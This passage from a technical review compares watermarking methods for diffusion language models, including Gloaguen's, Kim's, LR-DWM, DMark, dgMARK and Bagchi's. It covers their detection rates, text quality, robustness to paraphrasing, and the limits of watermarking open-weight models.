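Kim and colleagues found that the method of Gloaguen and colleagues favors repetition. The detector counts each combination of context and token only once, but the sampler keeps favoring green combinations that are already in the text. Kim and colleagues' sampler does not favor these repeats. It also uses vocabulary groups learned so that likely alternatives fall into different groups. If a green list contains both alternatives, or neither, the sampler has little to choose between. A small added network predicts how each candidate would change the model's predictions for its neighbors.

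The table gives their results for LLaDA on 600 prompts, with up to 256 tokens per text. The judge is another language model that scores quality from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of texts with heavy repetition.

| Watermark | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% | Judge | Repetitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 9.12 | 19.3% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, δ = 2 | 51.3% | 24.8% | 9.13 | 19.3% |
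| Kim and colleagues, δ = 2 | 69.5% | 44.0% | 9.29 | 18.2% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, δ = 4 | 96.0% | 91.3% | 8.62 | 26.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, δ = 4 | 96.2% | 92.7% | 9.32 | 14.3% |

At δ = 4, the new method detects hardly any more texts, but it avoids the loss of quality. The 0.1 per cent column matters for large-scale use because a university that checked 10,000 essays written by people would wrongly flag about 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and about 10 at 0.1 per cent.

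Code is much harder to watermark because its syntax leaves few choices of token. At δ = 4, Kim and colleagues detected the watermark in only 18 to 23 per cent of programs, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Paraphrasing also removed most of the signal, leaving an AUC of 67 to 75 per cent for the two methods in the table. Using the added network makes generation about 1.5 times slower than using the model's current predictions.

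*LR-DWM*, by Raban, Fetaya and Chechik (2026), biases the choice of each new token based on its left neighbor, its right neighbor or both, depending on which are already in the text. It therefore needs no predictions about missing words and adds almost no time or memory. Its detection rate was still 98.8 per cent after 10 per cent of the words were deleted, but it also dropped sharply under paraphrasing. An earlier method, *DMark* by Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), fills in the missing context with the model's predicted tokens. In Raban and colleagues' measurements, DMark had a similar trade-off between detection and perplexity but nearly doubled peak memory use.

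### Watermarks without green lists

*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) hides the watermark in the order in which the model writes words. A key divides the vocabulary into two halves, one for odd positions and one for even. The sampler draws a candidate for every open position and gives priority to committing those that belong to the half assigned to their position. At a threshold of z = 4, the method detected the watermark in 93 to 96 per cent of news-like texts, but on creative writing the rate ranged from 68 per cent for Dream to 98 per cent for LLaDA.

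Hong and No's sampler chooses positions after seeing the candidates, which changes the output even if the model's predictions are perfect. They argue that order would make no difference to an ideal model, and that their method doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose ten independent positions can each hold one of two equally likely words, one from each half. Normal sampling would put five words in the right half on average. This sampler would average about nine, because it can pass over a wrong candidate and draw again at the next step.

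Their claim that the watermark survives paraphrasing also looks doubtful. In Kim and colleagues' tests, its AUC after paraphrasing was 52 to 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, generate the sampler's random numbers from the key and each token's position, without using context. They detected 96.0 per cent of LLaDA's marked texts and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of unmarked ones. They prove that the method preserves the model's distribution at every step, yet the average judge score fell from 8.3 to 7.6. The proof covers each step separately, but the sampler reuses the same random numbers at a position in every step. The method also repeats the numbers along the text so that the watermark survives deletions, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the numbers'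 distribution.

### Writing order and parallel steps

Gloaguen and colleagues obtained their 99 per cent detection rate with a sampler that writes in random order. Even without a watermark, Kim and colleagues measured a typical perplexity of 7.0 for LLaDA in random order, compared with 3.7 in its default order. In the default order, the same watermark at δ = 4 raised perplexity only to 4.5 and was detected in 96 per cent of texts. When the model writes strictly from left to right, the repair adds almost nothing, because the context is always available.

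The tests provide less evidence about fast parallel writing, because Raban and colleagues used 300 steps for 300 tokens, and Hong and No also wrote one token at a time. If a sampler writes two neighboring tokens in the same step, neither can influence the choice of the other, so Raban and colleagues' method loses the signal from that pair. Gloaguen and colleagues' rule can still use the predictions, but those don't show which words the sampler will draw together. A developer would have to measure detection again at the speed customers will use.

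All these watermarks also depend on the sampler, so anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without them. A company that sells access to its model can mark every reply, but the developer of an open model can't make its users do the same.
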